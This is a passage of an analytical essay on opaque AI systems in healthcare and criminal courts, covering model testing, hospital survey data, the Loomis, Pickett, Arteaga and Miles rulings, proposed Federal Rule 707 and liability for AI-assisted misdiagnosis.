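A model may also be reliable for a different question from the one the hospital needs to answer. London uses this point to defend the pneumonia models that associated asthma with lower risk. Their predictions were correct for patients who received the usual care, but using them to decide who needed that care would have been a mistake. London therefore wants hospitals to use a model only for the exact decision it was tested on.

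That is good advice, but a test can harm patients before it reveals a mistake. Researchers found the asthma problem by reading a rule. A trial in which hospitals sent "low-risk" patients home would have revealed it only after patients died.

### When a doctor disagrees with the model

One of the papers in Blackman and Veerapen's review argues that a doctor whose diagnosis conflicts with a black box may be in a "rationally irresolvable situation", because there are no reasons to examine. The model's record does give the doctor something to go on. Suppose that the model is right 90% of the time and the doctor 80%, and that their errors are unrelated. On a yes-or-no question, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

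model right, doctor wrong: 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases

doctor right, model wrong: 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% of cases

The model is therefore right in 18 of every 26 disagreements, or 69%. But the doctor may know something relevant about the patient, such as that a shadow on the X-ray is an old scar. The doctor should probably give way if the model has already accounted for the scar, but not if it has mistaken the scar for a tumour. The 69% is an average over both situations, and only a faithful explanation or a further test could show which one applies to this patient.

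Blackman and Veerapen argue that explanations are unnecessary when a model recommends a treatment, because a doctor who has other evidence can weigh the recommendation against it, and one who has none could not judge an explanation anyway. But to weigh two pieces of evidence properly, the doctor has to know whether they overlap. Without an explanation, a doctor who knows about a scar, for example, cannot tell whether the model has already taken it into account.

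Hospitals could reduce this problem by recording when doctors and the model disagree and checking later which was right. Doctors would then know, for instance, that in these disagreements the model is usually right about small tumours but usually wrong about patients with scarred lungs.

### Does justice require an explanation?

In *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Da Silva responds to a political objection from the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure. Maclure argues that organisations must be able to explain and justify decisions that affect people's vital interests, including their health, and that they can't do so with a black box.

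Da Silva replies that justice requires good reasons for using a medical tool and a chance to challenge decisions, and that neither requires knowing how the tool works. Ethics boards, regulators and professional bodies already provide such reasons for drugs that nobody fully understands. If a tool had performed well for years on varied groups of patients, but SHAP gave a strange explanation of its recommendations, Da Silva would keep the tool in use and investigate the strange result. That seems right, because SHAP values can easily mislead.

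The argument is less convincing when a model rations care. A patient who doubts a diagnosis can ask for another test, but a patient whose score puts them low on a transplant list can only ask for the reasons. Da Silva believes black boxes can meet a widely used standard for fair rationing, which requires public decisions, relevant reasons and a chance to appeal. But if the patient is told only that the score generally works well, they have little to base an appeal on. Blackman and Veerapen accept part of this objection. They think fairness rules out black boxes that decide on their own, but not those that advise a human decision-maker.

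Da Silva defends at least the lower-risk tools, provided they are rigorously tested, but concedes that critics often find regulators' standards of evidence too low and that some tools are not regulated at all. This leaves much of the testing to hospitals.

### Ways to test a model

| Test | What people do | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| External validation | Run the model on records from places that did not supply its training data | Whether it works elsewhere | Problems at hospitals outside the test |
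| Silent trial | Run it on current patients and hide its outputs from staff | Whether it is accurate here and now | How staff will respond to it |
| Randomised trial | Show its outputs for some patients or wards, chosen by chance | Whether patients do better | Rare harms and later changes |
| Monitoring | Keep comparing outputs with outcomes once staff use it | Drift | Errors that the model's own effects disguise |

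The hidden run of Epic's sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, a silent trial, showed how well the scores predicted sepsis but could not show whether alerts would save lives. A 2026 review, *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, argues that good predictions are not enough reason to adopt a model. It recommends asking whether the model changes care in a measurable, safe and equitable way.

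A randomised trial is the most direct way to find out, and it is also the closest equivalent to the evidence behind lithium. However, it needs many patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference by the usual statistical standard, each group needs about this many:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the death rates without and with the model. If 20% of sepsis patients die without alerts and 18% die with them, n is about 6,000 sepsis patients in each group. If 4.1% of hospital visits involve sepsis, as at Michigan, the trial needs about 147,000 visits in each group, or 294,000 in total. A small hospital could not run this trial alone, but the vendor of a model that hundreds of hospitals use could organise it. Wong and colleagues analysed 227,091 visits at only four health systems.

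*Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* (2026) found that 16 of 19 proposed frameworks for managing AI in healthcare emphasise monitoring. But a model can look less accurate when its alerts help prevent illness. Suppose that 100 patients are about to develop sepsis and a model flags 60 of them. Prompt treatment prevents sepsis in 20 of the 60, so the patients the model helped most look like false alarms. The records now show 80 cases, of which the model flagged 40, so its measured sensitivity has fallen from 60% to 50%. The hospital could get a fair measurement by hiding the scores again for a while, but it would then have to withhold alerts that seem to work.

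### How many hospitals test their models

A national survey reported by ONC, the US government's health-technology office, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their health records in 2024 (*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, 2025). Most of these hospitals had tested at least some of their models on their own data. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* gives lower figures for hospitals that tested all or most of their models.

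| Test in 2024 | At least some models | All or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Monitoring after introduction | 79% | 58% |

Hospitals are testing their models more thoroughly. In 2023, only 63% had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, and 45% for bias. But in 2024, more than four in ten still could not say that they had checked most of their models for bias. The survey was meant for the person who knew most about each hospital's information technology, yet 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had tested its models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether it had tested them for bias.

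Among hospitals that used predictive AI, independent hospitals were much less likely to test and monitor their models than those in larger groups. In ONC's breakdown, which appears to count only hospitals that tested all or most of their models, 41% of independent hospitals tested for accuracy, 31% tested for bias and 38% monitored their models. The figures for hospitals in larger groups were 76%, 62% and 62%. Independent hospitals were also less likely to use predictive AI at all (37%, compared with 86%).

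Other surveys are less favourable. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) cites one in which 47.4% of hospitals did not assess accuracy and 51.4% had no procedure for assessing bias. All these figures are self-reported by hospitals. A hospital could count as having tested a model even if it checked the model only once, on a few hundred patients, or found a serious fault and kept using it.

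These questions were about predictive models, but hospitals have since turned to other kinds of AI. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use was writing up notes from recordings of appointments. Such notes are harder to test than a sepsis score because, although an invented symptom may be easy to spot, someone has to listen to the recording to find a missing one.

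For many hospitals, the weak point of the reliability argument is the premise that the model has passed the tests. A hospital has good grounds to use a black box as one source of advice among others if it runs a silent trial, checks the model's performance separately for different groups of patients and keeps monitoring it, but not if it relies on the vendor's figures.

### Accuracy and reasons in court

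Courts can rarely do this testing well. Their records show arrests rather than crimes, and not what detained defendants would have done if released. A busy judge may also assume that a system is reliable without checking, a mistake that even philosophers writing about reliability can make. Durán and Jongsma describe COMPAS in a footnote as "a highly accurate AI system", although it predicts rearrest correctly only about 65% of the time.

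Better records would not solve the whole problem. In a type of case legal philosophers have long discussed, 98 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nobody can tell which two did not. A rule that finds all 100 guilty would be right 98% of the time, far more often than COMPAS. Yet convicting any of them on this basis would be unjust, because the rule does not depend on what each prisoner did.

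Bail is different, because the court has to estimate what someone will do, and evidence about similar people is often the best available. But the law limits which facts a court may hold against a defendant, and an accurate score could depend on a fact that the law excludes. The court can't tell whether it does without knowing the reasons for the score.

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues more broadly that accuracy cannot replace reasons in any AI system that exercises power over people, because even correct decisions look arbitrary if the people affected cannot learn the reasons for them. Legitimacy here means that people accept the power as rightful, and Abiri cites research showing that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when the authorities explain them.

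However, acceptance is a poor standard for a court. In the Dublin study of imaginary rulings, explanations raised trust even though nothing showed that the rulings were sound. Maclure's argument gives a better basis for requiring reasons, and it is stronger in court than in a hospital. A patient can usually refuse a treatment, but a court can lock people up against their will, so it should be able to justify each person's detention to them. Da Silva's reply about medical tools doesn't easily apply to courts, because a regulator's approval might justify consulting a risk score, but not detaining a particular defendant.

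Abiri does not require an explanation for every AI output. Where one is impossible, institutions could publish the principles the system follows, send short letters giving reasons when the consequences are serious, and offer a second review. In court, this means the judge has to give reasons for detaining someone if the model cannot supply them.

### Are judges' reasons any better?

Judges may also make up their reasons afterwards. Hatherley and colleagues quote the philosopher John Zerilli and others, who write that people are "frequently mistaken about their real (internal) motivations" and can invent justifications later. A judge might detain a defendant out of dislike and then cite missed court dates as the reason. It would seem unfair to accept this from judges but demand true reasons from a machine.

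According to Da Silva, Maclure answers by looking at the whole institution instead of the individual judge. Hearings and appeals expose a judge's stated reasons to criticism, whatever went on in the judge's mind. Judges are also held to the reasons they state. If a ruling depends on missed court dates and the record of them is wrong, a higher court can overturn it. A model's score, by contrast, stays the same when a post-hoc explanation of it turns out to be wrong. Even an insincere judge has to find reasons that the law allows and the facts support, which rules out some decisions.

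Requiring judges to give written reasons may not rule out many decisions. In a close case, a judge could probably write acceptable reasons for either outcome. A judge could also follow an opaque score and then write a ruling that cites only the defendant's criminal record. The ruling would look properly reasoned even though the score had decided the case.

Researchers could find out how often this happens by running a trial like the one in Dane County, which randomly assigned whether the judge saw the risk score. The new trial could also collect written reasons for each decision. If seeing the scores changed the decisions but the written reasons never mentioned the scores, those reasons would be as unfaithful as a language model's explanation that leaves out the patient's insurance.

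## Can a person challenge a court outcome that rests on an opaque system?

If a secret score influences a sentence, the defendant can appeal against the sentence but may have no way to challenge the score. To contest a system's output in court, defendants have to know that the court or the police used the system, see the information that went into it, test how it turns that information into an output, and receive reasons they can dispute. If defendants know about a system, US courts generally let them see its inputs. Courts disagree about how far defendants may test the system's method, and even a defendant who wins that right may never receive the material needed to do so.

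### Eric Loomis's sentence

The best-known ruling on a secret score is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three charges, on the understanding that the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

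The report prepared for the judge included COMPAS scores, which rated Loomis high risk on all three of the tool's scales. It also carried a warning that such scores were not meant to decide how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor asked the judge to use them anyway. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five of supervision.

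Loomis argued that the court's use of the scores had denied him due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. He mainly claimed that defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he couldn't check the accuracy of a secret formula. Earlier courts had held that a judge may not rely on a confidential report that the defendant has had no chance to deny or explain. The Wisconsin justices thought his case was different, because he had the same copy of the scores as the judge. He could also check the 21 questions and answers listed with them, such as the number of times police had arrested him (12), and argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong.

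This does not really answer his complaint. Like Glenn Rodríguez, who found a mistake on his COMPAS form, Loomis could have corrected a wrong answer but could not have shown how much the error changed his score. He also could not find out whether the formula gave arrests too much weight.

He also argued that using COMPAS violated his right to an individualized sentence, because it predicts how groups behave. The court accepted that a sentence based on the score alone might violate this right, but held that considering the score alongside other facts gives the judge more information about the defendant. It also noted Wisconsin's estimate that corrections staff would disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases. They can override the score when they disagree, and the court expected judges to use the same discretion.

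The third claim concerned gender. Loomis believed that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, while the state replied that it only compared men with other men. Because the formula was secret, neither side could prove its version, and the court ruled without knowing which was right. It held that using gender made the scores more accurate either way, because men reoffend more often than women, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender. Men do reoffend more often, but that doesn't show that this formula gave gender the right weight.

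All seven justices upheld the sentence. The trial judge had said after sentencing that it would have been the same without COMPAS, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged it if the judge had never mentioned the scores. So even if the court had ruled COMPAS unlawful, Loomis might not have spent less time in prison.

### Limits and warnings

The Wisconsin Supreme Court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges also may not treat the scores as the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

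These limits are hard to apply. The court allows judges to consider a score when deciding whether supervision in the community would be safe, but the usual alternative is prison, so the score can still affect whether someone is imprisoned. Requiring independent reasons doesn't show how much the score influenced the sentence, because a judge can follow the score and then justify the sentence on other grounds.

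Reports that contain COMPAS scores must also warn the judge that:

- the company has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and it needs constant monitoring as populations change;
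- its makers designed it for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, argues that the court failed to protect defendants' due process rights. A 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* criticises the warnings in particular, because they don't tell judges how strong the criticisms of COMPAS are, and because judges lack the means to evaluate such tools and are under pressure to use them.

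The warning about minority offenders does not help a judge decide whether to discount a Black defendant's score of 8. In Broward County, COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than White ones, but its flags were about equally reliable for both groups. A judge who lowered every Black defendant's score would therefore make the scores less accurate as predictions.

Wisconsin's warnings are also identical for every defendant, so a judge can't use them to decide whether Loomis's score deserves more doubt than another person's. In Qazi's trial, the doctors who did better had seen a separate reliability rating for each AI recommendation, so they knew which ones to check.

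Two justices agreed with the result but had reservations. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed in a separate opinion that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. That distinction would be difficult to enforce. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS works and that "few answers were available". The court had refused, over her objection, an offer from the developer, Northpointe, to file a brief.

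The strongest argument for the court's decision is that sentencing already depends heavily on intuition, and a tested tool may improve on it. That is a reason to use statistics, but not to keep them secret. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017.

### The source code of a DNA program

New Jersey's courts have allowed defendants to go further. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the state's Appellate Division considered TrueAllele, a program for DNA samples that are too small or too mixed for ordinary analysis. In April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. The officers arrested Corey Pickett and another man within a few blocks, and police found two guns and a ski mask along the men's routes. Ordinary analysis linked Pickett to the mask but could not interpret the samples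 from the guns. TrueAllele linked him to one of the guns.

Programs of this kind report a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA data if the defendant contributed / probability of the data if an unrelated person contributed instead

A ratio of 1,000 means that the data are 1,000 times as probable if the defendant contributed. It does not mean that the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the defendant left the DNA. If 10,000 other people were equally likely to have left it before the test, the odds afterwards are 1,000 to 10,000, or a chance of about 9%. (The judges' own description of the ratio blurs this distinction.)

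To calculate the two probabilities, the program has to make assumptions, such as how often a real DNA fragment goes undetected or a stray one contaminates the sample. Different programs make different assumptions and can give different answers for the same mixture, and nobody can check those answers by working out the correct ratio by hand.

Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, testified for the prosecution. Before cross-examining him, Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code, the written instructions that make up the program. Perlin said that the code had about 170,000 lines and would take one person eight and a half years to read. He also said that a leak could damage the company because at least ten other groups had developed similar software.

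Cybergenetics let people test the program online and offered to let Pickett's expert look at the code on strict terms. The defence proposed different terms.

| | Cybergenetics' terms | The defence's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing | At a time and place the company chose, under supervision and on video | On a stand-alone computer supplied by the company |
| Notes | Handwritten only | Inspection notes and screenshots of relevant lines |
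| Software | No running of the code | Any software needed for the review |
| Penalty for a breach | Automatic $1,000,000 fine | Civil and criminal sanctions |

Both versions excluded experts who worked for competitors. The trial judge denied the defence's request, and Pickett appealed.

### How the court weighed trade secrecy

The New Jersey Appellate Division, an intermediate appeal court, accepted that the code was a trade secret. But it said trade secret law exists to stop competitors from stealing information, and a defendant is not a competitor. The judges wrote, "Hiding the source code is not the answer." A protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it, could protect the company and still let the defence examine the code.

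Under the test the judges set out, whoever wants to keep information from the defence must first show that it is confidential. The defendant must then show a "particularized need" for it. To assess that need, the trial judge considers whether there is a rational basis for disclosure (including what the defence's expert says), how specific the request is, how the court can protect the company, and anything else particular to the case. Pickett met the test, mainly because a software expert, Nathaniel Adams, had written a 24-page declaration explaining what he needed and why.

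The prosecution's strongest argument was that testing a program shows whether it works, so nobody needs to read its code. TrueAllele had been the subject of 36 validation studies, seven of them in peer-reviewed journals, but Perlin had co-written six of those seven and advised on the other. Two computer scientists who supported Pickett argued that a program can be right about every sample in a study and still wrong about an unusual one, because a fault may affect only certain kinds of data. Another group pointed out that the version used in Pickett's case was newer than all the studies the prosecution cited.

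Eighteen courts outside New Jersey had refused to order independent review of the code. The New Jersey judges were not persuaded by this number because those courts had relied largely on Perlin's testimony and studies, and later courts had relied on the earlier rulings.

The judges had better evidence from New York City, where the medical examiner had developed a similar program, FST. It had also passed validation studies, and prosecutors used it in thousands of cases. When a federal judge made the code available, reviewers found that the program left some parts of the DNA out of the calculation without notifying the user. Experts who supported Pickett said this tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The medical examiner later phased out FST.

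The judges' other main example is weaker. They cited coding errors in STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele, that had affected 60 cases. But they accepted the prosecution's point that testing had first revealed those errors, and STRmix (2021) complained that some briefs in the case contained incorrect information about its software. Together, the two examples suggest that a defence expert should be able to read the code and also run it, as Adams had asked.

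Prosecutors asked for the ruling to be reconsidered. Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021) reports their argument that the ruling relied on incorrect information. But the test has survived, and New Jersey's highest court applied it in 2026.

Unlike many defendants, Pickett knew that a program had been used in his case, because the prosecution wanted to use TrueAllele's results in court and had to prove that they were reliable. In other cases, the police can use a program to find a suspect and then leave its results out of the trial.

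### A face match from another state

The New Jersey Appellate Division dealt with this situation in *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023). In November 2019, a man robbed a store in West New York, New Jersey, hit an employee with a pistol and escaped with $8,950. Detectives sent a still from the security footage to a state police centre, which searched its database with facial recognition software and found no match. The centre offered to try again with a better image, but the detectives sent the footage to New York City's police. A detective there picked out a new still, ran a search and named Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match".

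Police in New Jersey then showed two witnesses Arteaga's photo along with those of five other men. The employee chose Arteaga, and so did the store's manager, who had not been there during the robbery but thought she recognised the robber from an earlier visit.

Arteaga's lawyers asked for 13 items, including the name of the software, its source code and error rates, any edits to the image, details of the database and the analyst's qualifications. The prosecution handed over two: the matched photo and the list of candidates with their scores. The trial judge refused to order the rest because, in her view, the software had only supplied a photo, and the police had arrested Arteaga because the witnesses identified him.

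The appeal judges disagreed, because a wrong match can lead to a wrong identification. A small calculation with invented figures shows how. Suppose that the software wrongly matches one in every 100,000 pairs of photos of different people, and that the police search a database of five million:

false matches = 5,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 50

All 50 people resemble the robber by the software's measure, but the robber may not be in the database. If a detective puts one of them in a line-up with five men the software didn't select, an honest witness could easily pick the lookalike. The witness's confidence is then weak evidence that the software was right, so the defence needs to know the software's error rate and the size of the database.

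The judges ordered the prosecution to provide all the remaining items. They rejected its suggestion that Arteaga should obtain them himself, because New York's police had done the search for the prosecution. Trade secrecy was hardly an issue, since the prosecution had not argued that anything was too confidential to disclose. But the judges allowed the prosecution to use the witnesses' identifications at trial.

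Arteaga never received the information. New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) reports that prosecutors told him they could not provide the details, largely because the search had taken place in another state. By then he had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial, and he pleaded guilty so that he could go home to his children. His plea doesn't show whether the match was correct, and nobody outside the police has been able to test it.

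The state's public defenders told New Jersey Monitor that prosecutors in other cases also claimed to have no information about the software, or told defence lawyers to seek it themselves. Some vendors require police to sign non-disclosure agreements. A right to test a system needs a penalty for withholding the material, such as excluding identifications that came from the search. Otherwise, a defendant in jail may have to choose between waiting for the information and going home.

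### How much the police must disclose

In June 2026, in *State v. Tybear Miles*, the New Jersey Supreme Court narrowed the Arteaga ruling. The case concerned a fatal shooting in Jersey City. An informant who had not seen the shooting watched footage from nearby and recognised a man he knew as "Fat Daddy". Police ran a photo from that man's Instagram profile through facial recognition software, and a police report recorded a "positive match" with Miles.

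The results were less clear than that. The prosecution's four pages appeared to show two searches. Miles took the first five places in one list of ten, with five different photos, but came eighth in the other. The state police had no record of any search, and the public defender's office thought the source of the results was very unclear. Relatives and acquaintances recognised Miles in footage from before the shooting, but no witness identified him as the gunman.

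Miles's lawyer asked for the same 13 items as Arteaga, and the trial judge ordered all of them. The justices unanimously objected to using the list as a checklist. They upheld the order for information that identifies the software and shows how the police used it, including its version, performance figures, database and operator. They also upheld it for the original photo, any edited copies and the possible matches. They reversed the order for the source code and other proprietary information, because nobody had yet applied the Pickett test. Miles's lawyer had told them he didn't know whether the code would help. Miles can ask for it again if he shows a need.

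This is a form of the staged disclosure that Cofone and Strandburg recommend, and it suits facial recognition well. TrueAllele's code implements a mathematical method that people wrote, so an expert can check the code against the method. Facial recognition software learns from thousands of images, and its code may reveal little about why it matched two faces. Testing it on the kind of photo the police used in their search would be more useful. Michael King, a biometrics expert who advised the court, also explained two points that a defence lawyer can use without reading any code: the similarity scores are not probabilities in the usual sense, and police may set a low threshold so that the list fills up.

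A defendant may need an expert to show why the defense needs the code, and that expert may be unable to explain what is wrong without seeing it. Arteaga and Pickett both had detailed statements from experts. A defendant whose lawyer can't find or afford an expert will probably get only the basic information.

*New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026), by EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief in the case, describes the ruling as requiring the state to disclose any use of the technology. The justices were more cautious, writing that the basic information would be the minimum for a fair trial "in most cases" and that the details depend on the case. Because Miles already knew about the search, the court did not have to decide what happens when a police report omits one, and defendants who never learn of a search cannot request information about it.

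The New Jersey Supreme Court sets no definite penalty if prosecutors again fail to produce the material. It leaves the remedy to the trial judge, which is still more than Arteaga had in practice.

### Proposed Rule 707

Federal courts have considered a rule for machine-generated evidence. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that calls an expert has to show that the testimony will probably help the judge or jury, is based on enough facts, and uses reliable methods that are reliably applied to the case. The requirement builds on *Daubert* (1993), in which the Supreme Court required trial judges to check whether expert evidence is scientifically valid. But Rule 702 does not clearly apply when a party offers a program's output without an expert.

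Proposed Rule 707 would have closed this gap. It would have applied Rule 702's four requirements for admission to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if the same evidence from a witness would have had to meet them. The proposal exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

Critics objected that the rule might encourage parties to leave out the expert, leaving the other side with nobody to cross-examine. The committee anticipated this objection in its draft note, explaining that the rule was meant to protect against unreliable output when a party had already chosen not to use an expert. Both points have some force. Cross-examination helps only if the witness understands the program. But a judge also needs information to decide whether the program is reliable, and the rule did not give the other side a right to the program's code or test results.

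The law professor Andrea Roth argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that a machine's output can mislead a jury much as a human witness can, so opponents need ways to test it, including access to the program before trial. On this view, a reliability check by the judge is useful but not sufficient.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts evidence rules for the federal courts, held two hearings on the proposed rule and received more than 70 written comments. In May 2026, it decided not to advance the rule.

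Rule 707 probably would not have changed the outcome of the Wisconsin and New Jersey cases, even if they had been federal. The rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing, which is why the Wisconsin justices did not consider whether COMPAS would pass the *Daubert* test. In the New Jersey cases, Pickett's prosecutors had an expert, and Arteaga's did not plan to offer the software's output at trial. The rule would have mattered more if, for example, a prosecutor had asked a police officer to read out a program's result.

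### Judges who use generative AI

A judge can also bring an opaque system into a case without telling either side. In July 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors. Neals's ruling contained quotations that did not appear in the cases it cited, and Wingate's named people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

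The lawyers could find these errors without knowing about the AI, because a written ruling cites sources that anyone can look up. This is an advantage over a COMPAS score. But if a language model summarised the evidence for a judge and left out one side's best point, every quotation in the ruling might still be correct. The losing side could appeal on the ground that the judge had overlooked the point, but would not know to ask what the model had been given or had produced.

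Official rules differ on whether courts should record their use of AI. Guidance for judges in England and Wales advises against using AI chatbots for legal research and analysis, and holds judges personally responsible for whatever appears in their name. It doesn't generally oblige them to describe their preparatory work, so a judge may use a chatbot to summarise a document without mentioning it. In 2025, the High Court of Kerala, in India, adopted a stricter policy for the state's lower courts. It forbids them to use AI to reach findings or decide cases, and requires them to log each use of an AI tool and how a person checked the result. A losing party could examine such a log if the court let them see it.

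## Who answers for the harm when nobody can say why the system erred?

A person harmed by a faulty AI output may want an explanation of what went wrong, blame for whoever was careless, and money to live on. These can come separately. New Zealand, for example, pays people injured by medical treatment without requiring proof of fault. In most countries, though, an injured patient has to prove that someone was careless or that a product was defective, so a patient who can't get an explanation may not get compensation either.

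### One missed bleed, three possible defendants

Suppose a 45-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with a sudden, severe headache. An AI tool marks her brain scan as clear, the radiologist agrees, and the hospital sends her home. But the scan shows a small bleed, and two days later a larger one leaves her disabled.

She could sue the radiologist first. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, which discusses Romanian practice, states that a patient must show harm, fault, and a causal link between them. US negligence law requires much the same. She may be able to prove fault without understanding the AI, because another radiologist can read the stored scan and testify whether a careful colleague would have seen the bleed. The AI's opacity becomes a problem if the radiologist replies that it was reasonable to trust the tool. Whether it was reasonable depends on how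 often the tool misses bleeds in patients like her, which the developer may not have published and the hospital may not have measured.

For the causal link, suppose that 80 of 100 such patients recover with prompt treatment and 40 with delayed treatment. Of the 60 who end up disabled after a delay, 40 would have recovered with prompt care:

chance that the delay caused her disability = 40 / 60 ≈ 67%

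US civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so she has a good case on this point.

The hospital is usually liable for its employees' carelessness, but many US radiologists are contractors. The patient could also argue that the hospital itself was careless because it never tested the tool. She would then have to show that a reasonable test would have revealed the weakness and that the hospital would have acted on it. If the hospital kept no test results, neither side can easily show what a test would have found, and that hurts her case more than the model's complexity does.

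The developer is the hardest to sue. One missed bleed does not prove a defect, since a tool with 95% sensitivity misses five bleeds in every 100 even when it works as advertised. Many US states also expect the plaintiff to describe a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the harm. Nobody can pick out the faulty parameter among millions the way an engineer can point to a weak bolt in a car, so her expert might have to show that a different model would have caught the bleed without making worse mistakes elsewhere.

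The developer can also argue that the radiologist would have missed the bleed even if the tool had flagged it. If there is a 70% chance that a flag would have changed the diagnosis, the whole chain is less likely than not:

67% × 70% ≈ 47%

Courts rarely multiply probabilities like this, but the extra link is one more thing the developer can dispute. The review *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* also identifies proving causation as a main legal difficulty with black boxes.

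Her expert could still test the tool on altered copies of her scan, but only with the developer's cooperation and the same version of the tool, which may no longer exist.

### When the system changes after the training

In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) examine what happens when developers update a model. Update opacity means that users cannot tell why the new version gives a different output from the old one for the same input.

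Their invented example is a tool that advises emergency doctors whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient to a specialist centre, or wait and reassess. After eight months, the hospitals' CT scanners get new software, so the provider retrains the model on recent cases. Its average accuracy improves slightly, but it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and its advice on borderline cases changes more often.

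Four days later, a junior doctor who doesn't know about the change follows the tool's advice to wait. The patient, who should have been transferred, deteriorates. The provider can show that the model stayed within its approved limits throughout, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when it introduced the tool. But neither can show that the doctor knew how the tool had changed.

Ferrario and Hatherley propose that the provider record a set of measurements m when the tool goes into use (time t₀), repeat them after each update (time tᵢ), and warn users if the difference exceeds a threshold ε:

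Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

The simplest version of Δ adds up the absolute changes. Here is an example with invented figures:

| Measurement | At the start | After the update | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 91% | 1 point |
| Transfers advised, patients over 75 | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Transfers advised, younger patients | 15% | 13% | 2 points |

The total change is 13 points, which would trigger a warning at a threshold of five. If the provider measured only overall accuracy, the change would be one point and nobody would be warned.

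The warning could be a short banner that reads "Transfer advice for patients over 75 may differ", with a log of who acknowledged it. If the provider decided that a change was too small to disclose, it would have to answer for that decision. This would establish who knew about the change, which matters for blame, but not whether the update caused the harm. To find that out, investigators would need to run the old version on the same patient's data and compare the advice, so providers should also keep old versions.

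### Following the machine or overruling it

Doctors may be blamed for following a wrong output without checking it or for overruling a correct one. All ten doctors interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried that relying on AI without thinking critically could count as negligence. One also worried about the legal effect of recording whether they had accepted or rejected the AI's advice.

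Such records may exist whatever the doctor writes. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images. If the AI flagged a bleed and the radiologist dismissed it, the patient's lawyer can show the jury the exact spot the AI marked.

A needless follow-up scan rarely leads to a lawsuit, but a missed bleed with a recorded AI alert easily could. *Explainability matters* (2025) concludes that following the machine looks safer from a purely legal point of view. This gives doctors a reason beyond automation bias to defer to AI, and it weakens the human check meant to catch the AI's mistakes.

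More liability does not necessarily make doctors more careful with AI. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026), a theoretical analysis, finds that doctors may use AI too little when liability is moderate, because they want to protect themselves, and too much when liability is large, because the developer then has a stronger incentive to make the model accurate.

### What mock jurors decide

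The main evidence about jurors comes from experiments in which members of the public read about an imaginary lawsuit. Medicine@Brown (2025) describes one in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. Participants judged a radiologist more harshly when an AI had found what the radiologist missed.

Half the participants sided with the patient when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). This fell to a third when participants learned the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of its "clear" results that are wrong. If an AI clears 1,000 scans and ten of them show a bleed, the rate is 1%. A low rate is some evidence that this bleed was hard to see, so participants may have had a good reason to be lenient.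 They may also have been reminded that every test misses something.

A follow-up with 282 participants, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, varied how the radiologist worked. In each version, the AI flagged a scan as abnormal and the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleed. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of jurors blamed a radiologist who had looked at the scan once, and 53% blamed one who had looked twice.

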